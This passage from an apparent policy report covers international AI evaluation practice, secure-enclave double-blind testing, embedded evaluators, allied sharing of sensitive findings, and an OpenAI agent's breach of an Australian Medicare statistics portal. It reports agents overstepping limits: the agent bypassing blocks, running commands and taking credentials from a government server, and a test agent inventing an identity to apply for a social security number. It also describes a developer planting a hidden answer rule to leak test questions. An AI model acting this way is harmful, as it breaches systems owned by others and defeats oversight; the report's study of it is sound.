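The members turned these lessons into common advice in two stages. In early 2026 they published a list of points they agreed on, which appears in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it. Reports should describe each evaluation separately, explain methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work, and include estimates of uncertainty.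 They should also state how much effort testers put into drawing out the model's abilities (elicitation).

Fuller guidance was ready for the network's meeting in Seoul that July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is for third-party evaluators and builds on an earlier NIST guide, AI 800-2. It follows the order of an evaluation. According to UK AISI, it covers:

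- defining the objective and choosing suitable benchmarks
- making results comparable, through both the settings used to generate answers and the criteria used to score them
- improving elicitation step by step until the test measures what it is supposed to measure
- running the test, keeping appropriate logs and debugging

In 2024, the three institutes might have avoided most of the GSM8K discrepancy if they had used such records to compare their length limits and scoring rules before they started.

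The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which no person directly judges each answer and a language model often does the scoring (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). Automated evaluation works well for maths problems and for hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. It is less reliable for judging whether an agent behaved safely. In the third exercise, the AI graders disagreed with people on up to 41% of tasks.

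The members have postponed guidance on agents. They agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the tools and safeguards around a model, but they have not agreed on how. Singapore's institute has since proposed realistic test environments and measures that cover both an agent's result and how the agent reached it.

A realistic test environment can be dangerous, as AISI found in July 2026. The fraud and data-leak tests used only simulated tools, so the agents could not hurt anyone, but some agents seemed to notice the simulation. One invented an identity, used it to apply for a social security number and described the task as an exercise. Its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with a real form.

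Evaluators also need a rule for scoring an agent that starts a harmful task and then stops to ask a question. The human graders in the third exercise counted this as a failure, while some AI graders counted it as a pass. Few institutes have the resources to run every variation many times. France's institute suggests that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it.

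### Methods can be public when results are secret

Because the exercises relied mainly on public tests and open-weight models, institutes could take part without security clearances or special agreements with developers. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and graded the answers in Kiswahili. Canada contributed Farsi and Cantonese, and Singapore contributed Hindi. A small group of countries with privileged access to new models would have had more trouble finding that range of expertise.

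However, the joint exercises reveal little about the models that worry governments most. None of them reports on an unreleased model, a version with its safeguards off, or knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons. The report on the third exercise does not name the models tested. Governments have to share more sensitive findings through smaller groups, such as the partnership between Britain and Canada.

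Governments could not make much use of each other's secret results without comparable testing methods. Suppose CAISI told AISI that an unreleased model had solved 30% of a classified set of hacking tasks. AISI could not judge how alarming that was unless it knew the number of attempts, the token limit and whether anyone had checked the failures for faults in the test environment. In the pilot, the institutes resolved their disagreement by exchanging code and reading the logs together. They often could not do that with a classified test, so they have to agree on their methods beforehand, using material that is safe to share.

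The institutes can also use a public model as a reference to check their testing software. If AISI and CAISI get the same score for the same public model on the same public test, a later disagreement about a secret model is less likely to come from their software. However, agreement on maths problems is weak evidence that they would agree on safeguard tests, where the result depends heavily on how skilled the attackers are. Agreed methods also don't prevent a government from withholding an unwelcome result.

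Common testing methods also do not oblige anyone to provide access to models. In September 2026, when the US and Britain had belonged to the network for almost two years, the White House asked for new models to be kept from AISI.

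## Testing without handing over the model or the test: secure computing pilots

The institutes in the international network mostly tested public models with public questions, so neither they nor the developers had much to hide. When a government wants to test a closed model with classified or hazardous questions, the developer will not let the weights out of its control, and the government will not send its questions to the developer's computers. But the test can only run if the weights and the questions are on the same machine.

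Outside testers usually have to send their questions to the developer's servers, under a contract or a promise that the company will not record them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no developer that has given an outsider a copy of a frontier model's weights to keep test questions secret. Testers cannot easily check that a company keeps its promise, and questions can also leak by accident. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and others, who found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models they examined.

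Since 2024, several groups have tried to use confidential computing to test AI models without handing over the model or the test. Google ran the most ambitious pilot. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

### How a secure enclave runs a test

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer. Its chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it shuts down, so even the computer's owner cannot read the contents. The manufacturer also burns secret numbers into the chip, which the chip uses to sign statements that nobody can forge. These statements contain hashes, short fingerprints of software that change if anyone alters a single character.

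Google and its partners used software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools. A test runs roughly like this:

1. The developer or the tester rents the machine and starts the enclave. Whoever does so can switch it off, but gets no other privileges.
2. The enclave hashes each layer of its software as it loads and creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can lock data with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the enclave, can unlock it. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the public key.
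3. Each side checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes match the software it agreed to. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The developer encrypts its weights and code, the tester encrypts its questions and code, and both send them in. If someone had started a different program, the hashes would not match and neither side would send anything.
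5. Each side reviews the other's code, and the test runs only if both approve.
6. The enclave sends the agreed output to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The code in step 5 may itself be a trade secret. OpenMined lets either side black out parts of its code if those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data anywhere, such as adding tables of numbers. The other side can then approve the code without reading all of it.

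Both sides still have to trust the chipmakers, who keep the lowest layers of the software secret. They also have to assume that the chipmaker and the cloud company will not work together against them. The tester also has to trust that the developer sells the same model it submitted for testing, because an enclave can prove only which model it ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing the audited model's hash along with its result. The developer would then serve its customers from enclaves too, so that each customer could check the hash. That would be a big change to a company's business for the sake of a test. It would be easier for a government inspector to compare the published hash with the hash of the copy on the company's servers.

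### The pilots so far

| Pilot | Model | Hardware | Test data | Published running cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | Nvidia H100 chip and AMD processor on Microsoft's cloud | 5 rows of a public biology dataset | None | Finished in 28 minutes |
| University of Cambridge, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | Ordinary processors on Amazon's cloud | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | 51.4% on a general knowledge test |
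| Google with AVERI and MLCommons, then with Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Nvidia H100 chip and Intel processor on Google's cloud | Unpublished prompts on hazards and harmful content | None | Both tests finished; no scores published |

The 2024 pilot used a small public model in place of Anthropic's own and public questions in place of AISI's, so neither side put its own material at risk. Its purpose was to see how two organisations would agree on a computation, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest writing and approving a test that used five rows of data. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, later recommended a grant of $10,943,400 over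 two years for OpenMined to develop the method for frontier models, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*.

Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge measured the cost of running a model in an enclave. Their enclave had no graphics chip, so they had to compress the model, and it generated fewer than two tokens a second. The same model, uncompressed and running on an ordinary graphics chip outside an enclave, generated 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that figure compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. At the enclave's speed, one 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated network attack would take about 21 months.

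The uncompressed model also scored 58.9% on the general knowledge test, 7.5 points more than the compressed model in the enclave. The compressed model did about as badly outside the enclave, so encryption did not cause the gap. A government that tested a compressed model for dangerous knowledge could therefore underestimate what the uncompressed model knows.

Google's pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. AVERI ran the test, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI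 model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

The protection was weaker than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" in the technical report suggests. Google developed the model, owned the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the enclave's report. Google also found it too hard to rebuild the model from open-source parts, so AVERI could not have all of the code inspected or checked against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. The pilot made it much harder for Google to see the questions, but the testers still relied on Google's honesty.

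Hosting the enclave on a neutral company's cloud would remove much of that risk for the tester. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's stand-in model ran on Microsoft's machines. But this would increase the developer's risk, because the weights would leave its own infrastructure, which is what developers most want to avoid.

### How a score can give away the questions

Even an enclave that works perfectly releases a result, which can reveal something about the questions. Suppose a government has 200 secret questions about biological weapons, and the developer learns whether its model got each one right. The developer could give a copy of the model extra training in virology, run the test again and see which answers changed from wrong to right. Those questions would probably be about virology. After repeating this with a dozen copies, each trained in a different subject, the developer would know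 roughly what each question covers and could prepare its next model for the test.

A dishonest developer could do this much faster. It could submit a model with a hidden rule to answer properly if the question mentions anthrax and write nonsense otherwise. A right answer would then reveal that the question mentions anthrax. Each run would give the developer up to 200 bits of information, or one yes-or-no answer about each question in the test.

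If the enclave releases only the total, the developer learns a number from 0 to 200, or at most 7.7 bits (log₂ 201). The anthrax trick might show that the model answered 23 questions properly, but not which ones. If the enclave releases only whether the model reached a pass mark of 120, the developer learns one bit.

Repeated runs weaken this protection. A developer could change the hidden rule slightly each time and compare the totals, or submit many versions and publish the best score. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. If all 27 versions had a 50% chance of answering each of the 200 questions correctly, and their results were independent, the best would score about 57% on average by luck alone. Testers therefore have to limit both the number of runs and the detail of each result. An enclave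 makes this easier because it can record the hash of every model it tests.

Releasing less also makes the test less useful to the developer, because engineers who hear only that their model failed have little idea what to fix. They would learn much more from four subtotals, one for each group of 50 questions, and these would reveal at most 23 bits per run. The two sides can choose who receives which results, so the tester can keep the full marks while the developer gets the subtotals.

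### Hardware flaws, large models and agents

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues list several, including side-channel attacks, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing, and memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same memory. Defenders of enclaves reply that the signed report includes the version of the chip's internal software, so a tester can refuse to use a chip with a known flaw. This check does not protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows.

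The damage from such a flaw depends on where the enclave is. On a neutral cloud, the developer has more to lose, because stolen weights can't be recovered, whereas a government can replace leaked questions. On the developer's own cloud, the weights are no more exposed than before, but the developer's engineers have physical access to the machines holding the questions. This arrangement is probably too risky for classified questions, and none of the three pilots used any. For hazardous questions that are not classified, it is still much better than sending them in readable form.

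Today's largest models are also far too big for the pilots' hardware. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) said enclaves would need large efficiency gains before anyone could use them for frontier models. Google's pilot in August was a real advance on GPT-2, but its model was small enough to fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. The chips have to exchange data constantly, and the timing of those exchanges could reveal how the model works. Trask and colleagues want to use clusters of chips with encrypted connections next, but they have not tried this with a large model.

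Estimates of the computing overhead vary widely. Nvidia says enclaves on its chips lose less than 5% of their speed, and the Google pilot's report repeats this figure without measuring it. Schnabl and colleagues guess that a finished system with graphics chips might have an overhead as low as fivefold. Either would be manageable for 200 short questions, but a fivefold overhead would be a serious problem for long agent tests.

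Agents are harder to test in an enclave because they need tools, and often a network to act on, while an enclave is safest when nothing can leave it. Testers could put a simulated network inside the enclave or link several enclaves together. This would also have kept the agents in AISI's July test away from real people. But the simulation would need its own code review, and the developer could no longer watch the run for signs of misbehavior, so someone on the testing side would have to do that in real time.

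Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop automatically if a model altered its own weights or tried to break out, because the hashes would no longer match. But the enclave they describe hashes software as it loads, so it would have to keep checking during the run to detect a later change.

Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, so most of the remaining work may not involve hardware. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use the results for voluntary standards. Standard contracts and pre-approved test programs would save a good deal of time because the parties would not have to negotiate each test from the beginning.

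### Cheaper arrangements

Governments can also protect both secrets with guards, locked rooms and contracts.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Who might see the questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff at the developer's site | On the developer's computers | The developer, through its logs | Testers depend on the developer's systems |
| Secure room with supervised terminals | On the developer's computers or a neutral host's | Supervisors and whoever controls the terminals | Slow, and hard to use for thousands of runs |
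| Weights on a government network | On the government's computers | Only the government | The developer has to trust the government not to lose or misuse the weights |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted in a data centre | Only the tester, if the hardware and code are sound | Untried on the largest models |

Government staff on site need little new technology and can ask the engineers questions. They can also use deeper access without a copy of the weights leaving the building. But once they type a secret question into the developer's system, the developer may have it. The European Commission can reduce this risk by requiring the developer to switch off logging, but it has to rely on the developer to do so properly.

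A secure room gives both sides more control. Testers leave their phones outside, use terminals that cannot copy files, and take out only notes that a supervisor has checked. The supervisor should work for neither side, because one employed by the developer could read the test questions. The room suits a few experts who want to examine a model closely, but it is poorly suited to large test runs, such as ten attempts at each of 119 hacking puzzles.

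Holding the weights on a government network protects the test questions best, and CAISI can test open-weight models this way. For a closed model, this is the most demanding option for the developer, which must hand over its weights. The government would also need enough chips to run the model, the developer's software to run it properly, and very good security. This makes sense only for the few tests whose questions cannot leave government systems, such as classified nuclear ones.

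### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to another kind of on-site access, hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon did the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these "embedded evaluators" would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff.

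Embedding evaluators in AI companies and testing models in secure enclaves solve different problems. Embedded evaluators can learn how a company behaves, which test questions cannot reveal, but they cannot easily hide their questions from the staff they work beside. They are also private contractors, so a government would not automatically learn what they find.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies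 they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details within weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an embedded evaluator less, and much of the value of embedding comes from access to staff.

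The companies and the evaluators have argued most about publication. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quoted two people who said both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

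The companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The bar is reasonable, although it will further shrink the small pool of qualified people. Having employees watch would make their colleagues less candid, because few people will describe a safety problem to an outsider while a colleague listens.

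METR's work inside Anthropic gives some idea of how embedding evaluators might work. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data, scores of unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the project separate from the embedded evaluators but a good illustration of their value, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

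METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, explains that the redactions make the public rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. A government could have read the evidence in confidence and checked that judgement, but Anthropic had arranged the review with METR alone.

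## Sharing sensitive findings between allies: the UK–Canada partnership and the Five Eyes

A government that finds something dangerous in a model has to decide which allies to tell. Members of the international network did not need to exchange secrets for their joint exercises. Britain and Canada have said they will use the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. These channels protect secrets well, but their secrecy rules can also keep a finding from the engineers who could fix the problem.

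### What Britain has agreed with Canada and Australia

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was visiting London, as Telecompaper's *Canada, UK extend AI security partnership* reports. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will hold regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. They will also work on common standards and improve how they share information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

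In 2024, the UK and Canada sounded firmer about sharing staff. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence* said they would put measures in place for secondments and share computing resources, including AISI's priority access to a British research computing service for joint work. Canada has since taken at least one concrete step, pledging $1 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI safe and reliable, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

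Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a similar memorandum with Australia in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The two institutes are to share information on AI capabilities and risks, conduct joint research and support the international network, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement will "open the door to staff exchanges". Neither summary mentions a way to share classified findings.

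Australia and Canada published the full text of their own agreement in March, the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). It is not legally binding and expressly does not authorise the two countries to share classified information. Each country should treat what it receives as confidential, but need only "seek to provide reasonable notice" to the other if it wants to disclose it. Testers can use an agreement like this to compare methods, but they would need another route to share a working cyberattack. The reference to Five Eyes channels is therefore the most useful part of the UK–Canada announcement, although the announcement does not specify which channels are "appropriate" or what the two countries will report.

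The Five Eyes countries have discussed AI more often than they have described new ways to share findings about it. On 22 June, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) carried a warning from the heads of six of their cyber agencies that frontier models would transform cyberattacks and defence within months. They advised business leaders to install security updates faster, replace old systems and prepare for breaches. They called their own sharing of threat information critical to collective security, but announced no new mechanism for it.

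Security ministers from the five countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. They discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny and compared lessons from crisis exercises. They also committed to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). News of the White House's request to keep new models from AISI came less than a month later.

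### How allied channels protect a secret

Governments usually agree on how to protect each other's secrets before they exchange any. The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) describes general security agreements, binding treaties that commit each country to protecting the other's information about as well as its own. It lists eight of these agreements, including ones with France, Germany and Japan, but none with a Five Eyes country.

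Britain and the United States rely on an agreement from 1961. In 2000 that agreement was itself classified, and a British defence minister told Parliament that he could not release it without both governments' consent (Hansard, 2000). Canada has security agreements with all four of its Five Eyes partners (Public Services and Procurement Canada, *Greater opportunities for Canadian companies doing business with Albania*).

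Countries also have to match their classification levels. Britain uses OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. It generally treats an ally's CONFIDENTIAL information as SECRET, and an ally's RESTRICTED information much like its own OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, with some extra rules on encryption. Under the guidance, British officials should not require an ally's staff to hold SECRET clearance to read that ally's own CONFIDENTIAL material.

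Countries may need more specific rules for information classified below SECRET. The UK government's *Handling and Transmission of Classified and PROTECTED Information* (2023) sets out how contractors on a British and Canadian frigate programme handle British OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and Canadian PROTECTED A and B information. Those rules apply only to the frigates, but many reports about AI would probably be about as sensitive, so the two institutes could use similar rules.

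Anyone who reads allied information also needs security clearance. In Britain, a Security Check covers information up to SECRET, and the more intrusive Developed Vetting covers TOP SECRET. Someone who is neither British nor a national of the country that supplied the information usually needs the supplying country's written approval too, which could exclude some members of an international research team. Even a cleared citizen must have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information.

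Finally, the country that supplied the information decides who else may receive it, a rule known as originator control. Britain promises not to give an ally's information to a third party or the public without the ally's permission, even if the information is unclassified. Similarly, the naval nuclear agreement between Australia, Britain and the United States lets each country share its own information with outsiders but requires permission to share what it got from the other two, according to Security & Defence PLuS's *Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information Agreement (ENNPIA)* (2022).

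Originator control makes governments more willing to share, because they can tell one ally something without worrying that it will reach others. It also causes delays, because an official who wants to warn someone may first have to find the right person in the government that supplied the information and wait for permission. Officials have good reason to wait, because a damaging disclosure of confidential information from another state is a crime under Britain's Official Secrets Act.

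### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams also need to share sensitive but unclassified reports, because the people who repair software often have no security clearance. For this, the teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour-coded labels maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). The current version is *TRAFFIC LIGHT PROTOCOL (TLP)* (2022). Two summaries, *Traffic Light Protocol* and *System for classifying sensitive information*, explain what each colour permits.

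| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the named recipients, for example the people at a meeting |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other cyber defenders, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

A sender who wants to keep an AMBER report inside the recipient's organisation can mark it AMBER+STRICT. An earlier version of the scheme, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, required anyone who wanted to share a report more widely than its label allowed to get the source's explicit permission. This works like originator control, but without the vetting. It is quick and works across borders, but it depends on trust, because a label does not encrypt a document or make leaking it a crime.

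### A hypothetical case

Suppose AISI is testing an unreleased American model with its safeguards off. In a simulated network, the model takes over a type of router that hospitals, offices and government departments use in many countries. It exploits a flaw that the router's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. AISI and the governments it works with could face a very similar case.

AISI now knows that the router has a flaw and that the model can find and exploit such flaws. From the start, it should write separate reports for the router's maker and for governments. The maker needs the technical details of the flaw but does not need to know which model found it. Governments need to know what the model can do, but most of the officials involved have no use for the attack code.

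AISI would probably tell the developer first, on the same day. The developer can delay the release, add a filter and check whether anyone else has used the model to find the flaw. It may already have the attack code in its logs, in which case it would need to restrict who can read them.

If AISI had accepted a confidentiality term like the one in OpenAI's contracts with private assessors, it might need the developer's consent to warn the router's maker. The developer would probably agree, but might want AISI to wait until after the developer's launch. AISI could avoid this by insisting on a right to report software flaws to whoever can fix them. That right would complement the "priority technical access" that AISI gets under the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*.

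AISI should tell the router's maker next, within a day or so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) could help AISI reach the right engineers. AMBER+STRICT is the best label for the report because it limits sharing to people within the maker's organisation. RED would limit the report to the named recipients, who might need help from colleagues, while AMBER would let the maker pass details of an unrepaired flaw to its customers. If the flaw turned out to be in another supplier's component, the maker would have to ask AISI before forwarding the report, so AISI needs someone available to answer quickly.

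**The US government.** American agencies would want to know at about the same time, because they may use the router and can find out whether other American models have the same ability. The developer might tell CAISI. AISI could also tell CAISI directly, because Britain made the discovery and can decide who hears about it. AISI would probably classify the attack code as SECRET and send it over a secure government network.

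If American testers had the model first, as the White House wanted in September, they might already know about the flaw, and an American intelligence agency might want to keep exploiting it. Originator control would not let that agency block AISI from sharing what it had discovered independently, so Britain could still tell the model's developer. But Washington could ask AISI to keep quiet, and AISI would know that its access to the next model might depend on its answer.

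Britain could tell Canada about the finding straight away if it were entirely British. If AISI had used secret test material from the US CAISI, or if the two institutes had run the test together, Britain would probably have to ask Washington first. A policy from the late 1940s, reproduced by the US State Department, required Britain to get American consent before giving other countries information "of U.S. or of U.S.–U.K. origin". While waiting for an answer, Britain could send Canada a warning based only on what British testers had found.

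The warning would also have to reach the right people in Canada. The cyber agencies that signed the June statement already exchange threat information, but Canada's AI Safety Institute belongs to the industry ministry. The NCSC would probably send the report to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which would decide whether the institute needed to know.

If the report were marked SECRET and FIVE EYES ONLY, the Canadian agency could read it but could not forward it to an ordinary hospital. The agency would need an unclassified version with advice the hospital could act on, such as switching off remote access to the router.

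**The public.** The maker should normally publish a warning and a repair together, with the CLEAR label. Attackers can study the repair to find the flaw, so every router is at greater risk until its owner installs the repair. After publication, AISI could announce that the model had found a previously unknown flaw, without publishing the attack code. If criminals started using the flaw before the repair was ready, governments should warn the public at once and share whatever temporary fix they had, because waiting would mostly protect the criminals.

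### The case for a small group, and its cost

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each government independently had a 1% chance of leaking the router flaw before the maker repaired it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five governments and about 10% with ten (1 − 0.99^10). The Five Eyes also have established channels and long experience handling one another's secrets, so they can probably share a finding faster than a group that has to negotiate rules first.

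This is a good argument for telling few people while no repair exists, but a much weaker one for keeping a general finding about a model within the group for months. People in France or Kenya may use the same router, and attackers who break into a poorly protected network in one country can use it to attack another.

Many countries outside the group want this information. After AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In November, Norway reached an understanding with Britain covering best practice in testing and knowledge of advanced systems' capabilities and risks. The two countries' security agencies will handle cybersecurity matters, according to the Cabinet Office's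 *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) reports that South Korea's institute signed a memorandum with Canada's in July to exchange information on risks and evaluations.

Some countries outside the Five Eyes, including France, Germany and Japan, already have the treaties they need to receive secrets from Britain, so Britain could now send Japan a SECRET finding of its own. Canada's agreement with Japan took effect on 15 January 2026, but under its first article neither side has to share anything, according to the Government of Canada (2026). Britain would need American permission to share a finding that contained American information. Because the best closed models and many of the testers are American, the US government may end up deciding much of what other countries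 learn, even when Britain is willing to tell them.

When Britain first shares a finding with its Five Eyes partners, it could reduce this problem by setting a date for wider release. Other governments with suitable security arrangements might get the technical details once a fix was ready, and everyone else could get a public summary soon after. An ally that wanted a longer delay would have to ask for one and give a reason.

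### When the repairers cannot read the report

A finding can also be too secret for people inside the Five Eyes to use. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) uses SECRET for very sensitive information whose exposure could, for example, threaten someone's life or seriously damage national security. Working attack code for a hospital router could easily meet that definition. An official who follows the rules could therefore produce a report that the router's engineers cannot read.

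Getting the engineers cleared would take too long. Under the 2020 guidance, a British company needs an approved site to store an ally's information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above, and it cannot apply for that approval itself. The government also will not vet people until they have a confirmed need to see classified information. These rules are sensible for a defence contract that lasts for years, but they are badly suited to repairing an urgent flaw.

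Officials also have more incentive to overclassify than to share. They may be disciplined or prosecuted for disclosing too much, but may never hear about the routers that nobody repaired because they marked a report too highly. British policy tries to correct this by asking officials to balance the need to know against a "need to share". Recipients can challenge a document's classification, though only its creator can change it. But the engineers with the best reason to object would not have received the document and might not know it existed.

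Under British policy, an official can mark information EMBARGOED if it will be sensitive only for a limited time, and state when the restriction ends and how to handle the information afterwards. AISI could use this marking for government copies of the router report and end the restriction when the maker publishes its fix.

The more reliable solution is to write the unclassified repair report first. It would describe the affected routers, the flaw and how to reproduce it safely. AISI could send it to the maker under AMBER+STRICT. A separate classified report could then cover the attack code, the model's wider abilities and anything learned from intelligence. The maker's engineers could start fixing the flaw even if an ally took a week to approve sharing the classified report.

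## The Australian Medicare portal breach: how late a government learned

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The government learned of it 83 days later, from an email to a public mailbox. Australia's Five Eyes membership and its new AI security agreement with Britain did not oblige OpenAI, a private company, to tell the government anything, and allies can only pass on what they have been told.

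### What the agent reached

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It gave the model research questions, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and expected it to answer from published statistics. The model first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies there. When the portal blocked some requests, the model bypassed the restrictions.

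OpenAI reported in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that the agent ran commands on the government's server, wrote files to it, and retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials (such as passwords or access keys). It did not access individual patient or client records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since made it public, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). He was more worried that the agent had broken in without being asked to.

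OpenAI's models also visited other government sites:

- From the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, a model got configuration data and logs behind a public mapping tool, but no individual's crime records.
- From a health reporting system in Victoria, agents got configuration data and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been open to them.
- From the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public already.

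### The dates

The best record of who knew what is the almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline in Australian Eastern time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
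| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and informs the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber agency | 88 |
| 19 September | News reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
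| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

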